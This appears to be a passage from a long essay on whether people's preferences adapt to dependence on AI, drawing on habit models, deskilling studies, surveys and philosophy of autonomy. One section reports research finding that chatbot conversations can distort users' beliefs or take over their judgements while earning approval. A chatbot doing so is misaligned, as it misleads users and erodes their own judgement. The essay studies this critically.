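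Scholars disagree about how common adaptive preferences are, even in those cases. Robeyns thinks they are real, but quotes David Clark's judgement in development studies that the evidence gives the argument only limited support and is hard to interpret. Harriet Baber goes further in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), arguing that poor women who seem reconciled to their lot may still prefer something better, even if they don't pursue it. Choosing the best of several bad options doesn't show that a person likes it more than a good one. Similarly, a resident who uses the planning software without complaint might be delighted to have an officer visit.

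### Four ways to become content

What people want depends on their options and their values (the weight they give to things like time, fairness or pride in their work). Wants can change while values stay the same. For example, a commuter who prefers trains will want the bus when train drivers are on strike. At least four processes can leave people content with dependence on AI, and they affect values differently.

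The first is playing down what is out of reach. This may or may not change a person's values. Holton notes that the fox in the fable makes a mistake, because the grapes aren't sour. He still likes sweet grapes, and tasting one would correct him. A fox who stopped wanting grapes would be making no mistake, but his tastes would have changed. An officer might insist that site visits never told her anything, which the old files could disprove. If she instead agrees that she learned from the visits that the corner plot floods, but says she no longer cares about such things, her values have changed.

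People may also never form the desire. A recruit who joins after the visits have ended doesn't miss them, but her preferences haven't adapted, because she never wanted the visits. The office as a whole can come to value visits less without anyone changing their mind, because those who valued them retire. This can happen even when the option is still available. Robeyns describes research by Tania Burchardt on a cohort of British children born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to.

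People can also get used to a condition. *Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* analyses a model in which people's satisfaction in each period depends on the difference between what they get and what they are accustomed to. In a model like this, a lasting change for the worse hurts less over time. A resident may stop being annoyed by automated replies while still believing that a person should read her objection. Her values haven't changed, but she might come to take her calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. People may also get only partly used to something, as the moods of people tweeting about the weather suggested.

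Finally, people may lose the skill they would need to do without AI. They then prefer AI more strongly because the alternative really has become worse, which can happen without any change in their values or any self-deception.

### Habit and the two-hour report

Economists have a standard way of describing how past use affects present wants. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied it to cigarettes and heroin, and also to work, music, television and religion. They assumed that a person's underlying preferences are stable and that what changes is a stock of past use. In a simple yearly version, the stock s follows the rule

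s(t+1) = (1 − δ)s(t) + c(t),

where c is the amount a person uses in year t and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears off each year. Present use becomes more valuable as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more of it later. For people who look ahead, the extra value isn't enough to produce this, because they also count the future harm from a bigger stock. Their use rises only if the gain in value outweighs that cost.

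Suppose a planning officer takes two hours to write a report unaided and one hour with AI, so the AI saves her an hour. Some years later, she is so out of practice that the same report would take her four hours unaided. It still takes one hour with AI, so the AI now saves her three. If she values her time at £30 an hour, the most she would pay for the AI's help with a report has risen from £30 to £90. The software hasn't improved, and she cares about time, money and good planning exactly as much as before.

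The table shows how this might happen under Becker and Murphy's rule. A year in which AI helps with all her reports counts as one unit of use, and a quarter of the stock of past use is assumed to wear off each year. Each unit in the stock adds half an hour to the time she takes without AI.

| Years of full use | Stock of past use | Hours unaided | Hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
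| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Now suppose that she likes writing her own reports, and would spend up to two extra hours on each one for the satisfaction of doing it properly. The council makes her use the AI anyway. For the first two years, she would go back to writing them herself if she could, because it would take her less than two extra hours a report. In the third year, it would take more than two, so if the council then offers her the choice, she keeps the AI. She no longer wants to go back, although she values the work as much as before.

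That is how it looks if she thinks only about her next report. If she stopped using AI after her unaided time had reached four hours, the stock would wear off and her speed would recover. By the same calculation, she would be worse off than with the AI for the first three years and better off from the fourth, but her total gains would exceed her losses only after seven. These figures assume that she relearns as slowly as she forgot, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, an officer due to retire in five years would have a good reason not to stop. Becker and Murphy similarly argue that, other things being equal, older people are more likely to become addicted because they have fewer years left in which to suffer the consequences.

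The example also shows why enthusiasm for a tool can be a misleading measure of its benefits. If a researcher asked the officer how much time the AI saves her, she could truthfully say three hours a report. But two of those hours only make up for the skill she lost by using it. She is only one hour faster than a colleague who never used AI and still takes two hours a report.

A temporary need can start a lasting habit. In some versions of Becker and Murphy's model, accumulated past use has a tipping point. Below it, use dwindles to nothing, and above it, use climbs to a high level and stays there. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who started using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War and remained addicted at home, although they note that most veterans stopped. A council that borrows an AI system for six months to clear a backlog could also pass such a point if its officers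 get far enough out of practice.

Becker and Murphy optimistically assume that addicts foresee the consequences of their addiction. As some evidence that real people respond to such information, they cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States had fallen by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smokers had that report to inform them, but an officer who always uses AI has no occasion to find out that a task now takes her twice as long without it, so she can't take that into account.

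Whether the officer's preferences have changed depends partly on how "preferences" is defined. Becker and Murphy would say that her preferences are stable and that her stock of past use has grown. Becker later wrote, in *Habits, Addictions, and Traditions*, of the past's influence on "the formation of present preferences". The officer prefers the AI more strongly than before but has the same values, so both descriptions fit her.

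### Baselines and preferences

People may stay silent at a council meeting because their baseline has shifted or because their preferences have changed. Logicians who study preference change haven't supplied a good model of the difference. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* concludes that the theories proposed so far don't capture adaptive preferences well. But a small extension of the earlier moving-baseline model is enough to show how the two differ.

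As before, let D be the number of planning applications in every hundred that the AI system decides, and B the number that residents regard as normal. Let v be the weight they give to having a person decide, and K the cost of going back. They want the officers back if

v × (D − B) > K.

A shifting baseline raises B, a change in what people want lowers v, and lost skill raises K. Any of the three can happen without the others. In the table, the system decides 80 of every 100 applications. At the start, residents regarded 20 as normal, v was 1 and K was 20. The last column shows what happens if somebody reads out the old files and everyone judges by the original baseline again.

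| What has changed | B | v | K | v × (D − B) | Want the officers back? | And after hearing the files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1 | 20 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline only | 64 | 1 | 20 | 16 | No | Yes |
| Preference only | 20 | 0.25 | 20 | 15 | No | No |
| Skill only | 20 | 1 | 70 | 60 | No | No |

In the town where only the baseline has shifted, residents care as much as ever about having a person decide. They don't complain, because this year looks much like last year. When the councillor shows them how many cases the officers used to decide, they are appalled and vote to bring the officers back.

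Sometimes only a person's preference changes, and their memory of the past stays accurate. A retired council officer might remember the site visits, the eight-week wait and who used to decide what, well enough to correct a councillor's dates. He compares the present with that past and doesn't mind the difference. Reading him the old files won't change his mind, because he already knows what is in them.

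In the town that has lost only its skills, residents remember the old service and would love to have it back, but they vote against the motion because retraining would cost more than the service is worth to them. People who have stopped caring about the service would vote the same way. A council could tell the two groups apart by offering to pay for the retraining, which would change these residents' votes but not the retired officer's.

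The files work so well in the second town because the model treats the baseline as a belief, which people can correct by looking something up. Being used to something is harder to change. A resident can learn that it was once normal for a person to answer every letter and still feel nothing when the automated reply arrives. In the model, B would stay at 64 however many files she read. Where people have grown used to a change in this way, restoring the old service for a few months might do more than describing it.

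The weight v can also be negative. The councillors who think software is fairer than officers like the gap that would appal their neighbours, so showing them how far things have moved would only please them more.

These changes can happen separately, but one may well lead to another. When the officers' skills fade and K rises from 20 to 70, the old way of working is out of reach. The officers are then in the fox's position, with a motive to decide that the site visits were never much use. If they decide this, they will no longer want the visits by the time the council offers to pay for retraining.

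## What does the evidence show about people who use AI now?

Researchers who study AI users have mostly measured skill, because they can take the AI away and count correct answers. Far fewer have asked whether people notice a loss, and most of the evidence on changed preferences comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

### Fifteen minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the first twelve. The assistant had access to the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone.

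Participants could skip any problem. There was no penalty for a wrong answer and their pay didn't depend on their score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
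|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with the assistant could qualify by copying its answers. The final sample therefore kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, which had lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy fraction problems before anyone had help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Both gaps were clear again in the reading experiment, though it had far fewer people.

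How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But participants chose for themselves what to ask, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, although they had no more real help than the control group. People who turn down help evidently differ from other people in ways that three easy fraction problems didn't reveal, and the same may be true of people who ask for answers.

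People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, and the control group may have done better partly because it had just had more practice. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who had used the AI also gave up more easily. One is that after watching an AI finish a problem in seconds, people start to feel that two minutes is a long time. Their baseline for effort would then have shifted, and each use of the AI would make the next more attractive. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants how long a fraction problem should take. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through a job that paid the same either way.

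Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts an hour or a year.

### Learning with AI at hand

Longer studies of learners also find worse performance without AI. In a semester-long experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that tutored students instead of just giving them answers avoided some of this harm.

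Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside experiments, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which a student must solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to do word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable fall for ten- and eleven-year-olds.

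In supervised placement tests, the time college students spent on word problems hadn't fallen at all, which suggests they hadn't simply become quicker at them. They also hadn't learned the material as well. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that to about 53%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

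In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A college that relied on those tests would conclude that its students were getting much better at these problems when they were getting worse. Of the four steps of correction, the one that fails here is noticing, and supervised tests would fix it.

These students failed to acquire the skill more than they lost it, so they have no earlier ability of their own to miss. This makes them more like Pauly's young scientists than like an officer who is out of practice.

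Smaller studies have found similar effects. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. MIT News reports a study in which 67 people judged news headlines and images over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news when a chatbot helped them, but by week four they had become worse at judging new items alone.

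The kind of help matters, though, and some kinds may do good. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students different forms of AI support with diagnoses. Some students got only the AI's advice, some also saw how confident it was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente take their results to show that what students learned depended on the form of support. But the correct answer was "positive" in every case designed to test one hidden diagnostic sign, so a student who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would have seemed better at diagnosis.

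*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who trained conventionally. The study is weak evidence because it compared only six doctors and used past records instead of assigning doctors to one kind of training. Some of the opposing evidence is also weak.

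Much of the research that reports benefits from AI has a different flaw. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* points out that researchers have often tested learners while they still had the AI, which shows how well the learner and the AI perform together but not what the learner has learned.

### The Polish colonoscopies

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI system that draws a green box around possible growths on the screen, but the doctors had it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

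*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the AI arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. This matters to patients because higher detection rates reduce the risk of later bowel cancer and death.

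The doctors worked without AI in both periods, so the fall suggests that they themselves had changed. Some news reports misstated this comparison. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025) gives 28.4% as the rate with AI. If that were right, the fall would show only that the AI was useful.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop in detection, because the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The patients in the second period may have been healthier, or staff may have booked the more worrying cases for days when the AI was available. The researchers still found lower detection after the AI arrived when they adjusted for some patient differences, but they could adjust only for the ones they had recorded.

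They also told The Hospitalist that the decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised them because they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. A simpler explanation is that a centre that has three unusually good months by chance will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial, also describes the evidence as scarce. It reports that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on how much the AI helps doctors, despite promising results in randomised trials. If the AI helps only a little, even a small loss of skill could outweigh the benefit.

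### Noticing and minding

A doctor in the Polish study could hardly have noticed the decline. The 648 later colonoscopies come to about 34 for each doctor. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one. A difference of two patients in three months could easily be chance, and a doctor who misses an adenoma gets no sign of it.

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the doctors may have got used to looking for the green box, and compared this to drivers who rely on Google Maps. His team hadn't expected a decline, so they collected no data on its causes. Nobody knows whether the doctors felt less sharp, or whether they would have minded.

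People may find out which skills they have lost only when the tool is gone. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Many professionals expect something like this to happen to them. In a survey of American health-care workers reported in the same article, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. These people plainly still care about their skills. The dependent young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* said that their abilities were already declining. However, the survey figures don't show that anyone would accept slower work to prevent the loss.

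A chess study suggests that many people wouldn't undo their dependence on AI, or at least wouldn't manage to. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which some learners could press a button for AI help whenever they liked, while the system decided when the others got help. After 12 weeks, learners with the button had improved by 30% and the others by 64%. The learners with the button knew they relied on it too much but used it more and more.

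These learners thought they relied on the AI "too much", so they presumably saw their reliance as a problem, but their self-control failed. This differs from an adapted preference, just as a smoker who keeps failing to quit differs from one who has decided that coughing is fine. The first smoker may be glad if somebody hides the cigarettes, and these learners might likewise have welcomed a system that limited their use of the button.

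### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found more direct evidence, partly by accident, that people are unwilling to go back to working without AI. In early 2025 it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a larger study with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

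METR (2026) reported in February that more developers declined to take part this time because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants who answered its surveys said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

The obvious explanation is that AI had become much more useful. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. A person can refuse 18 hours of extra work without having an adapted preference. In the model of the planning town, this is a rise in K, the cost of going back.

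METR's own measurements show much smaller savings. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though in both cases the plausible range included no saving. These figures are too low if developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thinks they probably are too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

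METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which could also explain a good deal. Suppose a developer could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. At the old rate, he would earn $1,000 more from a 20-hour task without AI than from 20 hours of other work. At the new rate, he would earn $1,000 less. If the task took two hours with AI, he would lose only $100, which he may accept because he wants the task done anyway. He could therefore start holding back tasks that are slow without AI, even if his view of AI hadn't changed. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed.

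That leaves less for habit to explain, but habit may still play a part. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting "more used to taking an Uber". This sounds like the shift in expectations that Liu and colleagues suspect, but it is a single remark, and the developer may simply be describing a real difference in speed.

METR's method compares how long developers take with and without AI. It can't distinguish an improvement in AI from a decline in the developers' own skill, though they may not have lost any. If the planning officer who is out of practice took part, she would take longer without the software, and the method would count that as a benefit of the software.

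METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. If developers still refused to work without AI when the pay fully covered their extra time, speed and money would no longer be enough to explain their refusal.

### What users give a thumbs-up

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of what users approve of. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

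Sharma and colleagues examined whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if it affects one of these. A transcript seldom shows what people truly value or what they did afterwards, so the researchers rated the potential for harm, which they call disempowerment potential.

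One AI model first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking Claude's opinion on a moral question would count as mild. Regularly letting Claude settle what is right, for example by asking it whether you are a good person, would count as moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgement would count as severe.

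The researchers compared these ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who called everything mild would be off by more than one level only when the human chose severe. The rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

Severe cases were rare. In Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

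People usually entered these exchanges without Claude pushing them. They asked it whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and mostly accepted the answer.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations by using a different sample of more than 500,000, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't just reflect users giving higher ratings to conversations about relationships. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

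Ratings were below average where the conversation contained signs that a person had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own. Some people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, since regret was one of the signs they used. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with it would probably not have been counted. So the ratings alone don't show that approval falls sharply once people live with the results.

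Beliefs were the exception, because people who seemed to have adopted a false belief from Claude still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Some seemed to have acted on the belief, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. We can learn little from their approval about whether they were better off, because they judged the conversation by the belief it had given them. In terms of the four steps, these people are misinformed, and they might well change their rating if the belief were corrected.

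None of this shows that anyone's preferences have changed. People enjoyed being agreed with long before chatbots, and Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see whether the same person came to want more of this. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year of ratings, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether users had grown more comfortable asking Claude for advice, which would be a little like adaptation, or whether different people had started leaving ratings.

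Approval also matters because companies use people's ratings to train AI systems. If users give a chatbot high ratings for taking over their decisions, training might make it do so more. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They used 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make this behaviour much more or less common. This suggests that training neither strongly encourages the behaviour nor gets rid of it.

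### The return of GPT-4o

People can object loudly when an AI they use changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

The protests fit the simple model of the moving baseline, since the change was sudden. They also count against the idea that AI makes people passive. But the protesters wanted an AI system back, so they showed a will to keep their dependence. If enough people feel that way, a government that tried to reduce reliance on chatbots might meet stronger resistance than the companies did when they encouraged it.

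We can't tell from the protests how many people feel that way, because the protesters were self-selected. Most ChatGPT users moved to the new model without joining in.

### Keeping the last word

Survey participants describe themselves as more cautious about AI. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. All had used AI, and more than half used chatbots or similar tools at least daily. But when asked how much of a task they would hand over to an AI that could do all of it, they chose "the entire amount" only 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. On average, they trusted an AI agent less than a human worker, and trusted a human working with an AI about as much as a human alone.

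When participants described in their own words how the AI should do a task, some wanted it to do most of the work but leave the decision to them. One wanted an AI to find suitable appointment times but ask before confirming any. If most people feel this way, councils and companies will have trouble removing the final human approval, however good the software gets.

The numbers give only modest support for this hope. Participants explicitly kept the right to approve, choose or overrule in 8.8% of the answers that the researchers could classify. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so people who didn't mention approval may have taken it for granted. Still, the result doesn't show that most participants insisted on making the final decision.

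Participants who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than those who hadn't, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale after controlling for trust, age and many other factors. Using AI may have shaped their preferences, but people who like the idea of handing over a task are also presumably the first to try it. A single survey can't show which came first.

### Do the heaviest users worry least?

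So far, young people don't worry less about AI than their grandparents do, even though they use it more. They should worry less if each cohort takes its own level of delegation as normal. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of American adults under 30 thought that more use of AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 or over. Young adults were also more likely to expect it to damage people's ability to form meaningful relationships.

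Worry also does not seem to be fading as AI spreads. In the same survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and a majority wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. In Gallup's surveys, Generation Z, people born from 1997 onwards, reported being angrier and less excited about AI in 2026 than in 2025.

This is probably the best evidence against the pessimists at present. If familiarity quickly bred acceptance, the most familiar generation should show it first.

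Pessimists can reasonably reply, as they could about the dependent young adults, that these people are too old to be the right cohort. Even someone who was 18 in 2025 was about 15 when ChatGPT appeared, and can remember doing homework without it. The first people who can't remember that are still children, and in the ALEKS records the youngest pupils hadn't yet changed how they studied. Young adults may also worry for reasons that have little to do with lost abilities, such as finding a first job.

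Answers from different years are also hard to compare. A person who called herself "concerned" in 2021 may have been thinking of targeted advertising, while in 2025 she may have been thinking of a chatbot that writes her daughter's essays. If she no longer minds the advertising, her baseline has moved even though her answer is the same. People can therefore get used to a good deal while their reported concern stays steady or rises.

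### Standards over years

No study has yet measured whether the same people's standards change over years of using AI. A researcher would have to ask a planning officer, for example, whether software may acceptably refuse a loft conversion application that no person has looked at, and then ask her again about the same case in 2031. It would also help to know how much she had used AI in between, and whether colleagues who had used it less still gave their original answers.

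The existing studies are too short to show whether people lower their standards as they use AI, or they measure something else. Liu and colleagues observed people for 15 minutes, and the chess researchers followed their participants for 12 weeks. Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of ALEKS records to compare kinds of problem, without following individual students. Pew and Gallup can show how opinion shifts in the population, but not whether particular people have lowered their standards. Even on skill, which is easier to measure, Wu (2026) notes that relatively few studies have directly examined how AI assistance affects individuals over time.

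A study that starts after people have begun using AI can't measure what they thought beforehand. It would have to rely on their memories, which is the problem Papworth and colleagues warned about with fishermen and cod. It would also need a comparison group that still works without AI, and METR has already had trouble finding programmers willing to work without it on even half of their tasks.

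## How can adaptation be told apart from genuine endorsement?

Suppose a researcher followed a planning officer for five years and found that she now accepts automatic refusals she once thought scandalous. She may have adapted to the software, or she may have concluded for good reasons that it does the job well. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell the difference, and each works well on some examples and badly on others.

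### What does she prefer it to?

A researcher first has to find out what the person is comparing AI with. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she realises she lacks the talent to compose great music, she chooses philosophy. She always preferred philosophy to law, so this choice doesn't show that her preferences have adapted. They have adapted only if she now believes she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

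People can be content with their condition without preferring it. Enoch mentions evidence, discussed by Peter Railton, that people with permanent colostomy bags are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people with temporary ones. They would still rather live without the bag, so their preferences haven't adapted, even though they have got used to their condition.

For AI, a useful question is whether someone would want to work without it if doing so took no longer and paid just as well. Some of the developers who withheld tasks from METR's study might say yes. They would then be like a fox who still likes grapes but won't climb a cliff for them. Enoch doesn't count such a fox as adapted, because only his estimate of what it would take to get them has changed. Clear cases of adaptation are therefore harder to find than one might expect.

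People who say no are the difficult ones. They may have adapted, or they may simply dislike working without AI.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn looks for the answer in how the preference arose. He thinks people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly, and that some hidden influences prevent this. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience then wants ice cream, and would probably say they want it because it is delicious. If they learned about the advertisements, they might see the desire as an unwelcome craving, or they might find their own reason to buy ice cream. Either way, the advertisements would no longer fully explain what they want. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about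 it.

He objects to unconscious causes only when their influence depends on staying hidden, as it does with the fox and the sour grapes. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. The unconscious causes of hunger, which nobody decides to feel, are acceptable on this view.

An officer might call the old site visits useless only because the council has ended them. She couldn't keep this opinion if she understood where it came from, so the influence on her is covert. Getting used to automated replies and falling out of practice may also go unnoticed for years, but they still affect what people want after somebody points them out. Much dependence on AI therefore doesn't involve the kind of influence that worries Colburn.

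His account suggests telling the person how her preference arose and seeing whether she keeps it. But people are good at finding new reasons for old preferences. If the officer hears that her preference may be sour grapes, and replies that the visits wasted petrol, she may have found a real reason or made one up.

Enoch discusses a harder case, in which a young woman in a very conservative society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may know that her upbringing taught her to want this, and approve of it. The influence on her isn't hidden, yet it seems wrong to say that she has decided for herself. Colburn could answer that he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. But then a researcher can use his test to cast doubt on a preference, but not to show that it is genuine.

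### Letting her judge the history

In 1991 John Christman proposed a test that leaves the verdict to the person herself. As Enoch summarises it, a preference is autonomous if she would endorse it after reflecting on what caused it. The test doesn't require a theory of justice or of the good life. It also covers influences whose effects would persist after she discovered them. For example, a programmer might learn that his employer had set AI suggestions to appear before he had time to think, and he might resent this even though knowing about it doesn't restore his skill.

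A person has to know how she came to hold a preference before she can judge that history, and this may be difficult with AI. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and she keeps shopping there. In time other people come to see her as rather posh, and then she does too. She might have chosen the cheaper Aldi if she had gone by her own beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues stress that someone can depend on AI for a belief in this way and still feel that she made up her own mind.

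The woman who goes hungry is a counterexample here too. She could learn everything about her upbringing and still approve, because the same upbringing gave her the standards by which she judges it. Enoch thinks her wholehearted approval makes her less autonomous. Colburn makes a related point with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did. If people's wishes about their own desires always had authority, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance, which seems backwards.

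Residents of the planning town may be in a much milder version of this position. If twenty years of software have led them to think that good decisions are quick and consistent, they will remember the officers as slow and inconsistent. Their approval of the change would be sincere, but a researcher could learn little from it.

### Injustice in the causes

Enoch wants a test that doesn't depend on the person's own standards. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. Aesop's fox passes this test because nobody wronged him. He would fail it if the grapes had been his and easy to reach, and someone had unjustly taken them away.

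Enoch illustrates why the words "in the appropriate way" matter. He imagines that someone kidnaps him and holds him for years in a room with a piano and little else. He develops a taste for playing and keeps it after his release. The kidnapping was a serious injustice, but it doesn't make the taste any less his own. Enoch admits he can't fully explain why, beyond saying that the injustice seems incidental to the music. He also thinks that autonomy comes in degrees, and that people can make a tainted preference their own, perhaps by understanding the injustice behind it and endorsing the preference anyway.

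Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, replies with a good counterexample. A gay man in a homophobic society prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't stop street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with the others so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression shaped this preference directly, and he adapted to what was possible, but it would still be odd to say the preference isn't his.

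Pettigrew also worries that the test is circular. One sign of an unjust society is that its people don't get what they want. But suppose a society shapes people's wants and then satisfies them. To decide whether it is unjust, we have to know whether those wants count, and on Enoch's test we can't know that without knowing whether the society is unjust. A company could create the same puzzle if it trained a chatbot on users' ratings while the users learned to like whatever the chatbot did.

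Enoch can reply that people often recognise an injustice without consulting anyone's preferences. If the company lied to its users, it wronged them even if they are happy. The puzzle remains when nobody can point to such a wrong, which may be the case for many people who depend on AI.

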